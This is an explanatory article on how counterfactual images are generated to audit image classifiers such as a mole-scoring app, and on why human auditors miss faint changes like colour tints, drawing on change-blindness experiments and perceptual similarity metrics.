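# What human auditors miss when they review counterfactual images of a classifier's reasoning

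## Counterfactual images and the task given to an auditor

A counterfactual image is a generated copy of a picture, altered until an image classifier gives a different answer. The classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, often by giving each one a score between 0 and 1, and its inner workings are too complex for anyone to read its reasons from them directly. Auditors instead compare an original with its altered copy, or two copies altered in opposite directions, and list the differences. Each difference is a candidate for something the classifier uses, so the method depends on how well people see the differences.

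Scanoma, a smartphone app, contains a classifier that scores photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint of May 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained a generator (a model that produces images) to redraw a picture of a mole twice, so that the classifier would rate one copy benign and the other malignant. In one set of three images, including the original, the benign copy scored 0.08 and the other two scored 0.82 and 0.94, against a threshold of 0.50. Both copies in such a pair show recognisably the same mole on the same skin, but the pigment is usually darker in the malignant copy, and in some pairs the surrounding skin is pinker too. A dermatologist would accept darker pigment as grounds for suspecting melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. The pink tint, however, often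 covers the whole picture evenly and probably reflects the lighting or the camera's colour balance. An auditor who misses the tint will think the app's scores have a sounder medical basis than they do.

### Why auditors turned to altered images

The standard tool for examining image classifiers is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours each part of a picture by its contribution to the classifier's answer. Heat maps work well for features confined to one place. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recall a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a bright patch over the corner is enough to expose such a fault. They also count background textures and colour casts among the simple signals that neural networks tend to pick up. A colour cast covers the whole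 picture, so a heat map has no particular region to highlight.

Heat maps also have difficulty with attributes that overlap in an image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that may respond to a tumour's shape, size or texture. A heat map would mark the tumour in all three cases. Such cases are common in medicine because the relevant information often lies in texture and structure, as *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) points out. DeGrave and colleagues tried three well-known kinds of heat map on a skin classifier and learned only that its answer may depend on the lesion, and even that result varied with the technique. Su-In Lee, who co-led the work, explains in *More than skin deep*, an article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science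 school, that saliency maps suffice for many purposes but do not capture overlapping attributes that show up as differences in texture and tone.

An image pair contains the feature that matters but doesn't mark where it is, so the auditor has to search for it. A heat map does mark the location, though it leaves open what matters there.

Auditors don't have to spot differences between images when they already suspect a particular attribute. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, chose facial attributes in advance, generated faces in which the chosen attribute varied smoothly, and measured the average shift in a smile detector's score. A test like this can check whether the classifier's answer would change if a person had longer hair or a beard, and the organisers already know what they altered. But it covers only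 the attributes that somebody thought to include. Open comparison of image pairs is meant to find the attributes nobody thought of, and it relies almost entirely on what the auditor can see.

### What the generator aims for

Generators differ in construction, but most pursue some version of a single objective. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, state it as a sum of two terms. With the demand for realism written in as a condition, it reads:

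minimise over x′:  L(f(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′),  where x′ ∈ M

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered copy, f the audited model and y′ the target, meaning the answer the auditor wants the model to give for the copy. The loss L measures how far the model's output for the copy is from the target. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. If the target is "malignant", a copy with a probability of 0.08 has a loss of about 2.5, a copy at 0.50 has about 0.7, and a copy at 0.94 has about 0.06, so lowering the loss raises the probability of the target. The distance d measures how much the copy differs from the original, for instance by adding up differences between pixels. The weight λ sets how much this distance counts relative to the loss, so a larger λ keeps the copy closer to the original. (Some researchers, including Oueslati and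 colleagues, multiply the loss by λ instead, so a larger value allows a larger change.) M is the set of realistic pictures, which the technical literature calls the data manifold.

DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator that takes a picture and a target band for the classifier's score, one of ten between 0 and 1. Training penalises the generator when the altered picture scores outside the band, when a second network can tell it from a real photograph, and when the original cannot be recovered from it. Many newer generators add noise to the picture and then remove it step by step, steering each step towards the target answer.

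Realism is required because the two terms alone can be satisfied by a useless image. Even imperceptible changes can flip a classifier's answer, as Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) note in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, and the resulting noise reveals nothing to a viewer about what the classifier has learned. Boreiko and colleagues ran the search on an ordinary classifier and obtained adversarial examples, copies that it assigned to the target category with high confidence although they contained no meaningful change. Generative models help to exclude such images by confining the search to pictures that look natural. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal photographs, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones.

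A realistic copy can still be hard for a human viewer to interpret. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", where the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer may be a faint combination of unrelated pixels. They argue that it is better to change the mouth decisively and leave the rest alone. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) likewise recommends changing only a few meaningful features. The result also depends on how the distance between the original and the copy is measured. Boreiko and colleagues found that one common measure spread changes over the whole picture, including the background, while another concentrated them in single pixels of unnatural colour.

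None of the terms in the objective measures whether a person will notice the difference. The loss depends on the classifier's response, and the distance term penalises larger changes, regardless of what the auditor might need. DeGrave and colleagues adjusted the balance between the terms by hand until they could see the changes themselves.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with generating many image pairs. In the dermatology audit, each pair consisted of two altered copies of a photograph, one changed to raise the classifier's score and the other to lower it. If the generator slightly smooths the skin in every image it produces, both copies will look smoother than the photograph, so an auditor who compares the copies with each other will not mistake the smoothing for one of the classifier's reasons. A computer check then removes pairs whose members do not fall on opposite sides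 of the classifier's threshold, and human reviewers remove pairs with obvious flaws.

The two dermatologists then viewed the remaining pairs in a web-browser app. They did not know which copy was malignant, and the pairs from five classifiers came in shuffled order. A set of twenty pairs took about thirty minutes. For each pair, they said which image looked more like a melanoma and recorded the attributes that differed, with a direction for each: present only in image A, stronger in A, stronger in B, present only in B, or different. For the first hundred pairs, they typed the attributes in their own words. The team then merged these entries into a menu, combining items such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", and kept a free-text field for anything new.

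In each inspection, one auditor examines one pair of images. An attribute's score for a classifier is the share of all inspections in which the auditor recorded that attribute in a given direction. The team assigned an attribute to the malignant or the benign side only if one direction was recorded more than twice as often as the other. Attributes with high scores make up the account of what the classifier relies on, and the predominant direction indicates which way each one pushes the classifier's answer.

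Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a framework from Google Research that also combines generated images with expert review.

### Where a change can be lost

A change that affected the classifier's output can be lost at four points before it reaches the audit's findings. The most obvious is when the auditor doesn't notice it. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that how often an attribute appears in their counts may depend partly on how well the evaluators detect it, and that a visually subtle change can have a sizeable effect on a prediction.

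An auditor may also see a difference and have no name for it. The dermatologists could enter any attribute they "noticed and could describe". Their specialty has many words for pigment and skin texture, but probably fewer for a slight shift in the grain of the background. A menu may add to the problem, because clicking a familiar item takes less thought than describing a new one.

Auditors can name other changes but dismiss them as trivial. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), an experiment with artificial pictures of animals, one participant noticed that the background colour changed slightly in a couple of rows but did not "feel the change is significant enough" to matter to the machine. Such a judgement can be correct, since generators also make changes that don't affect the answer. The audit misses something only when the change did matter. In *When Good Observers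 Go Bad*, Rensink (2000) notes more generally that people may not report something they experienced because they consider it irrelevant, or because another task takes priority and they forget it before they can respond.

Finally, missed changes can affect the result even for an attribute that the auditors did notice. Suppose two auditors review 100 pairs each and record pinker skin 30 times in the malignant copy and 16 times in the benign one. Thirty is less than twice 16, so under the two-to-one rule, which is meant to keep small imbalances from looking like findings, the attribute has no predominant direction. It would have had one if the auditors had caught three more of the malignant cases. Averaging has a similar effect. If one auditor regularly notices a tint and the other never does, the average score is half of what the first auditor recorded.

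### Hits and false alarms

People sometimes overlook changes, but they also report changes that did not happen. *Differential Functioning of Retrieval/Comparison Processing in Detection of the Presence and Absence of Change*, a study of how people compare displays, notes that viewers easily mistake a changed item for an unchanged one and vice versa. A fair measure of an auditor therefore needs to include both kinds of error. The table gives invented figures for one auditor, one attribute (a colour tint) and 100 image pairs.

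| | Auditor reports a tint change | Auditor reports no tint change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tint changed | 24 hits | 16 misses | 40 |
| Tint did not change | 6 false alarms | 54 correct rejections | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of real changes that the auditor reports, here 24 out of 40, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged pairs for which the auditor reports a change, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone. Someone who writes "darker pigment" for every pair has a perfect hit rate for pigment, but their notes are worthless because their false-alarm rate is 100%.

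An ordinary audit fills in only the bottom row of the table. The organisers know that the auditor reported a tint in 30 pairs, but they have no independent record of which pairs differed in tint. The same total could come from an auditor who found 30 of the 40 real changes and reported no false ones. The organisers can fill in the upper rows only if someone knows beforehand which pairs differ in tint.

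### Change blindness and inattentional blindness

Change blindness is the failure to see large changes that people would normally notice easily (Simons and Rensink, *Change blindness*, 2005). A widely used demonstration is the flicker task, in which an original and a modified scene alternate on a screen, with a brief blank between them, until the viewer finds the difference. Most viewers eventually find it, but it can take them a surprisingly long time.

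Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible and unexpected while attending to something else. In the best-known experiment, viewers counted basketball passes while a person in a gorilla costume or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game. They missed the intruder 46% of the time, according to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*.

Rensink separates inattentional blindness from change blindness by what the viewer has to do. Seeing a gorilla requires attention to what is there at that moment. To see a change, the viewer must load part of the scene into short-term visual memory, hold it across the gap, compare it with what is now in view and, if nothing differs, move on to another part. A failure at any of these steps leaves the change unseen. Inattentional blindness vanishes once people suspect that they will be tested on the item, but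 change blindness remains high even among people who have been explicitly told to look for the change and have practised doing so.

This makes change blindness more worrying than inattentional blindness for an audit. Auditors know that the images differ, and their task is to find how, but in laboratory studies people can miss changes even when they know to look for them. Inattentional blindness may explain why an auditor who is focused on the lesion overlooks a ruler or a reflection at the edge of the picture. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a similar clinical case, in which radiologists readily see a guidewire left in a patient's body if they search for it, but can easily miss it if their attention is elsewhere.

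Some changes are too faint for viewers to see even when told where to look. *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness* distinguishes these from both kinds of blindness. Pointing to the spot is therefore a useful way to check why an auditor missed a change. If the auditor then sees the difference at once, the earlier failure was one of attention or comparison; if not, the generator made a change too faint for people to see.

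Applying either term to an audit remains an inference, because no published experiment appears to have measured change blindness directly in a review of counterfactual images. The tasks also differ. Simons and Rensink distinguish seeing a change happen from inferring that something has changed. An auditor with two still images side by side never sees the change happen and has to infer it. Having both images in view should help, but the auditor must still look from one to the other and remember the first while looking at the second.

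### What kinds of evidence exist

Few developers of counterfactual methods have checked whether people can use them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reported more than 100 methods across all kinds of data and cited a survey in which only about 7% of methods had been specifically tested with users. Much of the evidence on what auditors miss therefore comes from related fields.

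Computer measurements of generated images can establish what changed and by how much, but not whether anyone would notice. Perception experiments provide true hit and false-alarm rates because the experimenter made the change, and they can also identify what causes a miss by varying the display. However, they usually use everyday scenes and simple shapes, and their viewers are mostly volunteers with no special training. Research on radiologists and other trained viewers can show how far expertise helps, but much of it concerns the search for abnormalities in a single case, which is a different task from comparing two images.

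Controlled tests of counterfactual images come closer to the auditor's situation. Researchers show people altered images from a model with a known bias and score whether they find the bias. The images tend to be simpler than medical photographs, and there tend to be fewer biases to find. Expert audits, such as the one in dermatology, use realistic classifiers, images and reviewers, but there is no list of known biases to check their findings against, and the results record only what the experts named.

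## Computer measurements of what generators change

Some changes in counterfactual images are too faint for an auditor to see, so it helps to measure how large the changes are before asking how well people spot them. Software can detect differences of any size by comparing two images pixel by pixel or by measuring named attributes in each. Research with such tools has found that many counterfactual images differ only faintly from their originals, and that some of the differences don't affect the audited model's answer.

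### Why the smallest change is often invisible

The generator's objective rewards the smallest change that produces the target answer. For an ordinary classifier this change can be tiny, because a picture contains so many values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, each between 0 and 255. A simple classifier might multiply each value by a weight and add up the results, so that changing any value by one unit moves the total by 0.0001. If every value changes by one unit in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by about 15. If the total is the log-odds of "malignant", that rise can take the probability from below 0.001 to above 0.999, yet nobody would see a difference of one unit in 255. Real classifiers are more complex, but the same kind of coordinated change can mislead them.

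*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that counterfactual images and adversarial examples are solutions to the same problem, and that the choice of distance measure largely determines which of the two the search finds. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) met this difficulty while training the generator described in *Looking in the Mirror*. When they penalised pixel differences between the copy and the original, the generator learned to add invisible noise, so the copies looked like the originals but the classifier gave them the target answer.

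Restricting the search to realistic pictures does not always make the changes easy to see. Augustin and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to steer a diffusion model, a generator that works by removing noise step by step, and got hardly any visible change. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, had a similar result with photographs of the retina and a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The lesions that appeared in healthy eyes were barely noticeable, but the diffusion model did remove lesions from diseased eyes, even when guided by the ordinary classifier. How visible a change is can therefore depend on which answer the auditor chooses as the target.

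Bender and colleagues devised a test for changes that merely exploit a classifier's quirks. They trained a second network to imitate the classifier, then counted how many of the altered images that flipped the classifier's answer also flipped the imitator's. A real change of hair colour should affect both networks, whereas noise that works on one often fails on the other. For a classifier of blond hair, the share of flips that carried over ranged from 52% to 98% across four generators. The results were worse for a smile classifier trained on photographs in which a copyright tag tended to appear with one of the two answers. A generator called DiME changed this classifier's answer for 88.5% of the faces, but only about 12% of those flips carried over. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* attributes the low rates of DiME and another generator, ACE, to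 their faint, low-contrast changes, though the test doesn't measure visibility directly.

### Robust classifiers and cone projection

To steer a picture towards the target, a generator needs the gradient, which is a list of how the classifier's score would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Following the gradient is the quickest way to raise the score. In an ordinary classifier the gradient looks much like noise, so following it adds a noise-like pattern to the picture.

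An adversarially robust classifier is trained to resist small perturbations. Ilanchezian and colleagues trained theirs by altering pictures slightly to mislead it and penalising it when its probabilities for the altered and original pictures differed. Scattered tiny changes then have little effect, and the gradient favours larger structures that a person can recognise. Guided by this classifier, the diffusion model drew clearly visible lesions that resembled haemorrhages and microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels.

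Making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. When sorting eyes into healthy and diseased, the robust classifier of Ilanchezian and colleagues classified 90.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 92.4% for the ordinary one. Most of the eyes were healthy, and balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, fell from 80.7% to 74.4%. A bigger problem for an audit is that the robust classifier is a different model, and its reasons may not be those of the model under review.

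Augustin and colleagues proposed cone projection as a way to get visible changes for ordinary classifiers too. It combines the gradients of an ordinary and a robust classifier, which one can picture as two arrows starting from the same point. An imaginary cone surrounds the ordinary classifier's arrow, with its surface 30 degrees away from the arrow on every side. If the robust classifier's arrow lies inside the cone, the generator follows it. If it lies outside, the generator follows the nearest direction on the cone's surface:

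u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w⊥ ≈ 0.87 v + 0.50 w⊥

Here v is the ordinary classifier's gradient and w⊥ is the part of the robust classifier's gradient perpendicular to v, both scaled to length 1. Since u is only 30 degrees from v, a small enough step along u raises the ordinary classifier's score for the target.

The formula also shows where the copies may be unfaithful to the audited model. A very small step at right angles to a model's gradient leaves its score unchanged, so the part of u that comes from the robust classifier contributes nothing, at first, to the change of answer. Yet this part probably makes the change visible, since the ordinary gradient alone has almost no visible effect. Over many steps, the picture changes enough that the new structures also affect the audited model's score. The auditor can confirm from the final score that the copy as a whole has the desired effect,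 but not which of the visible changes were responsible. Ilanchezian and colleagues acknowledge that the features in the copies may depend on the method used to make the classifier robust. There is also the opposite risk, that a spurious attribute used by the audited model but not by the robust one stays as faint as before.

Bender and colleagues' generator, the smooth counterfactual explorer, needs no separate robust classifier, but it raises a similar question. It follows the gradient of a smoothed imitation of the audited model and uses the audited model only to check whether its answer has changed. In an experiment with artificial pictures of squares, it changed the model's answer for every picture, compared with only 2% without the smoothing.

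### Attributes that change together

Even a clearly visible change can be hard to interpret if several attributes change at once, a problem known as entanglement. The training pictures are often the cause. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) gives the example of beards, which appear almost only on men in photographs of faces, so a generator that adds a beard may also make the face more masculine in other ways. In medical pictures, the mixed attributes may include those an auditor needs to keep apart. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that some older generators fail on retinal photographs because their internal representation mixes the patient's attributes with the camera type, image quality and lighting.

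Strengthening the requested change can make entanglement worse. Many diffusion models have a setting that controls this strength, and *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that raising it also amplifies attributes that should stay fixed. The paper proposes sorting the attributes into groups and giving each group its own strength. This requires someone to name the attributes beforehand, which is a drawback for an open audit.

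The audited model may also rely on several attributes at once. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* describes a face classifier that used both hair colour and sex. The paper's generator could change one without changing the other, but the unchanged attribute still supported the original answer, and the answer flipped only about half the time. An audit that keeps only the pairs whose answer flips would discard many of these edits, even though each changed an attribute the classifier used. Recording how far the classifier's score moved would preserve that information.

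### Changes that come from the generator

A generator also makes changes of its own. Ilanchezian and colleagues noticed that their diffusion model seemed to smooth the picture when it removed lesions, which may be why viewers found the healthy copies easier to recognise as artificial. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that a generator is itself a model nobody can interpret, so it is hard to tell whether a change reflects the audited model's reasoning or comes from the generator itself.

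Their measurements suggest that such changes can be very large. For each collection, they measured the distances between pairs of different images and set a limit that 99% of those distances fell below. When the GANterfactual method altered brain scans, every altered copy exceeded this limit on two pixel measures, so it was further from its original than almost any two scans in the collection were from each other. Some of the diffusion model's copies looked like completely different samples.

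Kelly and colleagues propose a method that doesn't use a generator. For a scan classified as healthy, a program finds the most similar scan classified as diseased and identifies a minimal set of pixels responsible for that classification. It then gradually moves the pixel values inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels. If the classification doesn't change, the program tries a larger rectangle. On brain scans, the better of two versions changed the classification for 85% of the images while keeping them close to the originals. The edits are easy to trace but local by design, so the method seems poorly suited to revealing a tint that covers the whole picture. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

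Another response is to keep the generator and check its edits. Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, treat each edit as an "auditable hypothesis". They studied a model that scores how safe a street looks on a scale from 0 to 10. For each of 50 street scenes, a second model proposed up to five specific changes, such as removing graffiti from a particular wall, and an image editor made them. A further model checked whether the picture still showed the same place, whether the change was confined to the intended area, and whether the result was realistic and plausible. With up to five attempts for each proposal, 177 of 250 passed. Repairs to street lighting passed only 30% of the time.

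The safety model then scored the scenes before and after each accepted edit. Of the 177 edits, 95 raised the score by more than 0.1 points, and the other 82 had little effect or lowered it. An edit can be clean and easy to see without moving the safety model's answer in the expected direction. An auditor who notices pinker skin in a set of image pairs could use the same procedure to test whether pinkness alone changes the score. However, Tang and Law relied on a model to judge the edits and left human judgements for later work, and the procedure can only test changes that a person or program has already named.

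*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) takes its hypothesis from the audited model itself. When asked when a street photograph was taken, a vision-language model answered "1950s" and gave the cars as its main reason. The edit replaces them with cars from the late 1990s to compare the model's new answer with the old one. A map of the differences between the two pictures helps verify that the edit was confined to the intended area.

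### Where small size and visibility conflict

Bender and colleagues adapted three requirements for a good counterfactual from a 1993 proposal about explaining expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a problem. Fidelity means that the change is plausible and the audited model responds strongly to it. Understandability means that the recipient can take in the explanation quickly, so few features of an image should change. Sufficiency means that the explanation gives enough information to act on, so one picture may need several counterfactuals. For example, a classifier of blond hair might change its answer when the hair darkens or when a beard appears. An auditor who saw only the darker hair would miss the classifier's more troubling response to the beard.

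They measure understandability by sparsity, the degree to which the change is concentrated in one attribute:

sparsity = 1 − (average size of the other changes) / (size of the largest change)

If a separate network measures a change of 0.8 in hair colour and an average change of 0.1 in all other attributes, the sparsity is 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 0.875. If every change were ten times weaker, the sparsity would be 1 − 0.01/0.08, which is still 0.875. The score measures how concentrated the changes are, regardless of their overall size, so a perfectly sparse change may be too faint to see.

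Bender and colleagues also tested whether their images could help to repair a faulty classifier, but the user in that test was a program with access to the correct answers. The test shows that the images contain useful information, but not whether a person would find it. Chowdhury and colleagues list six properties (validity, realism, proximity, sparsity, diversity and faithfulness), and visibility is not among them. Proximity works against visibility because it requires the copy to stay close to the original.

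The retinal photographs show this conflict well, because Ilanchezian and colleagues varied the weight of the distance penalty. At a weight of 0.7, the lesions added to healthy eyes were few, small and sometimes blurred, and 27% of the attempts to turn a diseased eye into a healthy one failed to change the classifier's answer. At 0.3, there were more lesions, with sharper outlines, and the failures fell to 6%. At 0.2, the lesions were large and bright, but the blood vessels had also changed shape. Some vessels also became straighter in the healthy copies, and we can't tell from the images alone whether this reflects a real sign of the disease or is a side effect of the weaker penalty. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 and describe the choice within the range from 0.3 to 0.5 as a matter of judgement.

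But larger changes are not always more informative. Augustin and colleagues asked 20 people to judge copies from three methods. By one pixel measure, the team's own method made changes about twice as large as those of a second method, which kept very close to the original. Participants found meaningful changes in 62% of the copies from the team's method and 48% of those from the second. The third method made by far the largest changes, but participants found meaningful changes in only 39% of its copies. These percentages are not hit rates, because participants were judging changes rather than searching for them.

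### Linguistic perceptibility

One recent proposal measures directly whether the recipient of an explanation could put the change into words. Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, define linguistic perceptibility as the share of changed attributes whose verbal description also changes:

perceptibility = (number of attributes whose description changes) / (number of attributes whose value changes)

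The recipient supplies the vocabulary for the descriptions. Each word applies fully over a range of values, and neighbouring words overlap at the edges. Suppose a dermatologist describes five attributes of a mole photograph on a scale from 0 to 100. "Low" applies fully up to 30, "medium" from 40 to 60 and "high" from 70, and values in between get a mixed description. The figures in the table are invented.

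| Attribute | Original | Copy | Description of original | Description of copy | Value changed | Description changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment darkness | 50 | 80 | medium | high | yes | yes |
| Pinkness of the skin | 42 | 58 | medium | medium | yes | no |
| Irregularity of the border | 20 | 28 | low | low | yes | no |
| Amount of hair | 58 | 63 | medium | mostly medium to high | yes | yes |
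| Size of the mole | 45 | 45 | medium | medium | no | no |

Four attributes changed and two of them received a new description, so perceptibility is 2/4, or 0.5. Bensalem and colleagues call such a case partially perceptible and warn that it can be deceptive, because some of the changes needed to alter the model's answer remain hidden. In the example, the dermatologist would report the darker pigment and additional hair but not the pinker skin, even if it also helped change the answer.

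Linguistic perceptibility was not derived from anyone's eyesight, and it has more to do with whether an auditor has a name for a change than with whether the auditor sees it. A 5-point change in the amount of hair counts as perceptible because it crosses the edge of a word's range, but a 16-point change in pinkness does not count. If the dermatologist added "slightly pink" to the vocabulary, the score could rise even though the images stayed the same.

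Bensalem and colleagues tested the measure with a model that predicted late arrivals from tables of flight data. A standard method for generating counterfactuals produced 30.8% fully perceptible examples and 69.1% partially perceptible ones. Their own method produced 100% fully perceptible examples, as its design guarantees. Flight data already include measured attributes such as distance and departure delay, but with images, researchers must first measure the attributes, for instance by training a neural network to estimate each one, as researchers did for the artificial animals in the Two4Two experiments.

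### Why similarity scores cannot predict what people notice

Most developers rely instead on scores that compare whole images. The simplest add up differences between pixels. The L1 distance sums the absolute differences, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. Brightening a whole grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels by 4 units out of 255 gives an L1 distance of 200,704 from the original and an L2 distance of 896. Darkening only a square of 20 by 20 pixels by 100 units gives an L1 distance of 40,000 and an L2 distance of 2,000. The overall brightening is therefore about five times as large a change as the dark square by L1, but less than half as large by L2. Most people would surely see the square first, but neither distance measures what viewers notice.

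Other scores are designed to match human vision more closely. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Learned perceptual image patch similarity, or LPIPS, passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses. Mantiuk (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, tested 34 such scores against known properties of eyesight. LPIPS predicted fairly well how a busy pattern hides a faint change on top of it. SSIM gave too much weight to fine detail, which suggests that it may undervalue broad, gradual changes. The scores generally failed to capture how people judge contrasts well above the threshold of visibility.

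LPIPS may measure colour tints particularly poorly. *CHROMA* (2026) found that it responds inconsistently to slight changes in the relations between colour channels, and gives too little weight to some changes in a colour system designed to match human perception. The test did not involve viewers or ordinary tints, so it gives grounds for caution about diffuse changes but no estimate of the error. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several scores with the thresholds at which people begin to notice simple transformations, such as moving or rotating the picture. None of the scores reproduced all the thresholds, or even the order of people's sensitivity to the different transformations.

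Zaher and colleagues found that a change can be adversarial even when the measured distance from the original is small. On pictures of animals, the REVISE method produced copies closer to the originals than their own method did by the L2 measure (0.73 against 1.14), but the REVISE copies they show are adversarial examples. When they measured distance with the internal responses of a robust network instead, REVISE scored 2.70 and their own method 0.31. The robust measure detected the problem, but a large value on it doesn't mean that a viewer would see a large change.

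*CLPIPS* (2026) reports that standard scores agree only moderately with people's rankings of similar images, partly because the scores approximate an average viewer and don't adapt to a person or a specialist field. A pair of images would get the same score whether a dermatologist or a software engineer was looking at it.

A just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that people can reliably detect, is more useful for an audit because it is based on what people can see. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) fitted such thresholds for pairs of medical photographs, and found about 4.9 units out of 255 for brightness and about 2.64 units of ΔE, a standard measure of colour difference, for overall colour. The brightening of 4 units in the example above would therefore be just too faint to see, although its L1 distance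 was the larger of the two. Audit organisers could use the colour threshold to separate tints too weak to see from those an auditor could have caught. But the thresholds apply to an attentive observer, and an auditor concentrating on the mole may miss a tint well above them.

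## Laboratory experiments on noticing changes between pictures

People can miss a difference between two pictures even when it is easily visible and they are looking for it. Psychologists have studied such failures since the 1970s, often by changing one thing in a picture and timing how long viewers take to find it. Their experiments did not use counterfactual images, but they help explain why it is hard to compare two versions of a picture and which differences people are most likely to miss.

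### How a change normally attracts attention

In everyday life, people rarely have to search for a change. When a light comes on or a cup falls off a table, the brightness or colour at that spot changes abruptly. The early visual system registers this as a brief local motion signal, which draws the viewer's attention there.

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, argue that a short blank between two pictures hides the motion signal that normally draws attention to a change. Every part of the image changes when the blank appears and disappears, so motion signals arise everywhere and the one from the altered object no longer stands out. Eye movements have a similar effect because they blur the image on the retina, and so do film cuts because they replace the whole view.

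The viewer then has to search slowly, remembering and comparing one part of the scene after another, and can handle only a few objects at a time. In earlier experiments with brief displays of letters and simple figures, people did about as well as they would have by monitoring four or five items chosen at random.

Two still pictures side by side give no motion signal. Thornton and Fernandez-Duque (2000) include this arrangement among those that make changes very difficult to detect. An auditor who compares a benign and a malignant copy of a mole this way therefore relies on the slow search from the start.

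### The flicker experiments

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark designed the flicker task to find out whether people would still miss changes if they had plenty of time and knew that a change was coming. They took 48 colour pictures of real-world scenes and altered each by adding, removing, recolouring or moving one object. The original appeared twice for 240 milliseconds each time, then the altered version did the same, with an 80-millisecond grey blank after each showing. The picture switched every 640 milliseconds until the viewer pressed a key or a minute had passed. Viewers had to describe the change after pressing the key, which guarded against guessing. Each experiment had ten participants, who first practised on six examples.

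The team also wanted to know whether an object's importance made a difference. They asked five other people to describe each scene briefly. Objects that at least three of them mentioned counted as central interests, and objects that none of them mentioned counted as marginal interests.

Viewers needed an average of 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to find a change to a central interest. Changes to marginal interests took an average of 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds), and in some pictures more than 80 (about 50 seconds). When the team removed the blanks, the average fell to 1.4 alternations (0.9 seconds), and the gap between central and marginal interests disappeared.

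Size cannot explain the gap, because the marginal changes covered more than 20% more area on average. The changes were also similar in brightness and colour. Viewers took 10.4 seconds to notice a railing behind some people shift by about 3 degrees of visual angle, but only 2.6 seconds to notice a helicopter move about as far in another scene.

To test whether viewers had too little time to memorise each picture before the blank, the team replaced the two short showings with a single one of 560 milliseconds. The time viewers took to spot the change hardly differed. In a follow-up, *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (2000) let viewers study the original for eight seconds before the flicker began and asked them to remember as much as possible. This did not help either. These results suggest that, in an audit, a long look at the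 original photograph is no substitute for comparing the copies part by part.

A further 1997 experiment tested whether the flicker made objects hard to see. Before each trial, viewers read a word or two naming part of the scene. When the words named the part that changed, viewers found the change much faster, so the flicker had not hidden it. When the words were always correct, the difference between central and marginal interests was no longer significant. Words that named the wrong part slowed viewers slightly, but not by a statistically reliable amount.

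### Central and marginal interests in an audit

The advantage in noticing changes to central interests should carry over to an audit better than most laboratory findings. The viewers expected a change, knew what types were possible and could look wherever they liked for up to a minute, so neither surprise nor brief viewing can explain the advantage. In a photograph of a mole, the mole is surely a central interest, but the colour of the surrounding skin, a ruler at the edge and the grain of the background probably are not. If the classifier responds to one of these other features, the auditor is likely to take longer to find that change than a change in the mole, or to stop looking before finding it.

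Audit organisers could check this the same way, by asking a few dermatologists outside the audit to describe each photograph in a sentence or two and noting which attributes nobody mentions. A lack of reports from the auditors deserves the least trust for those attributes.

The experiment with cue words also suggests that prompting auditors to compare the lighting in the two copies might help them, as a correct cue did. The results give little reason to expect that an unnecessary prompt would slow them much, but it could still produce false alarms. The experiment was not designed to measure those, since a change was always present.

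### Small splashes and the limits of looking

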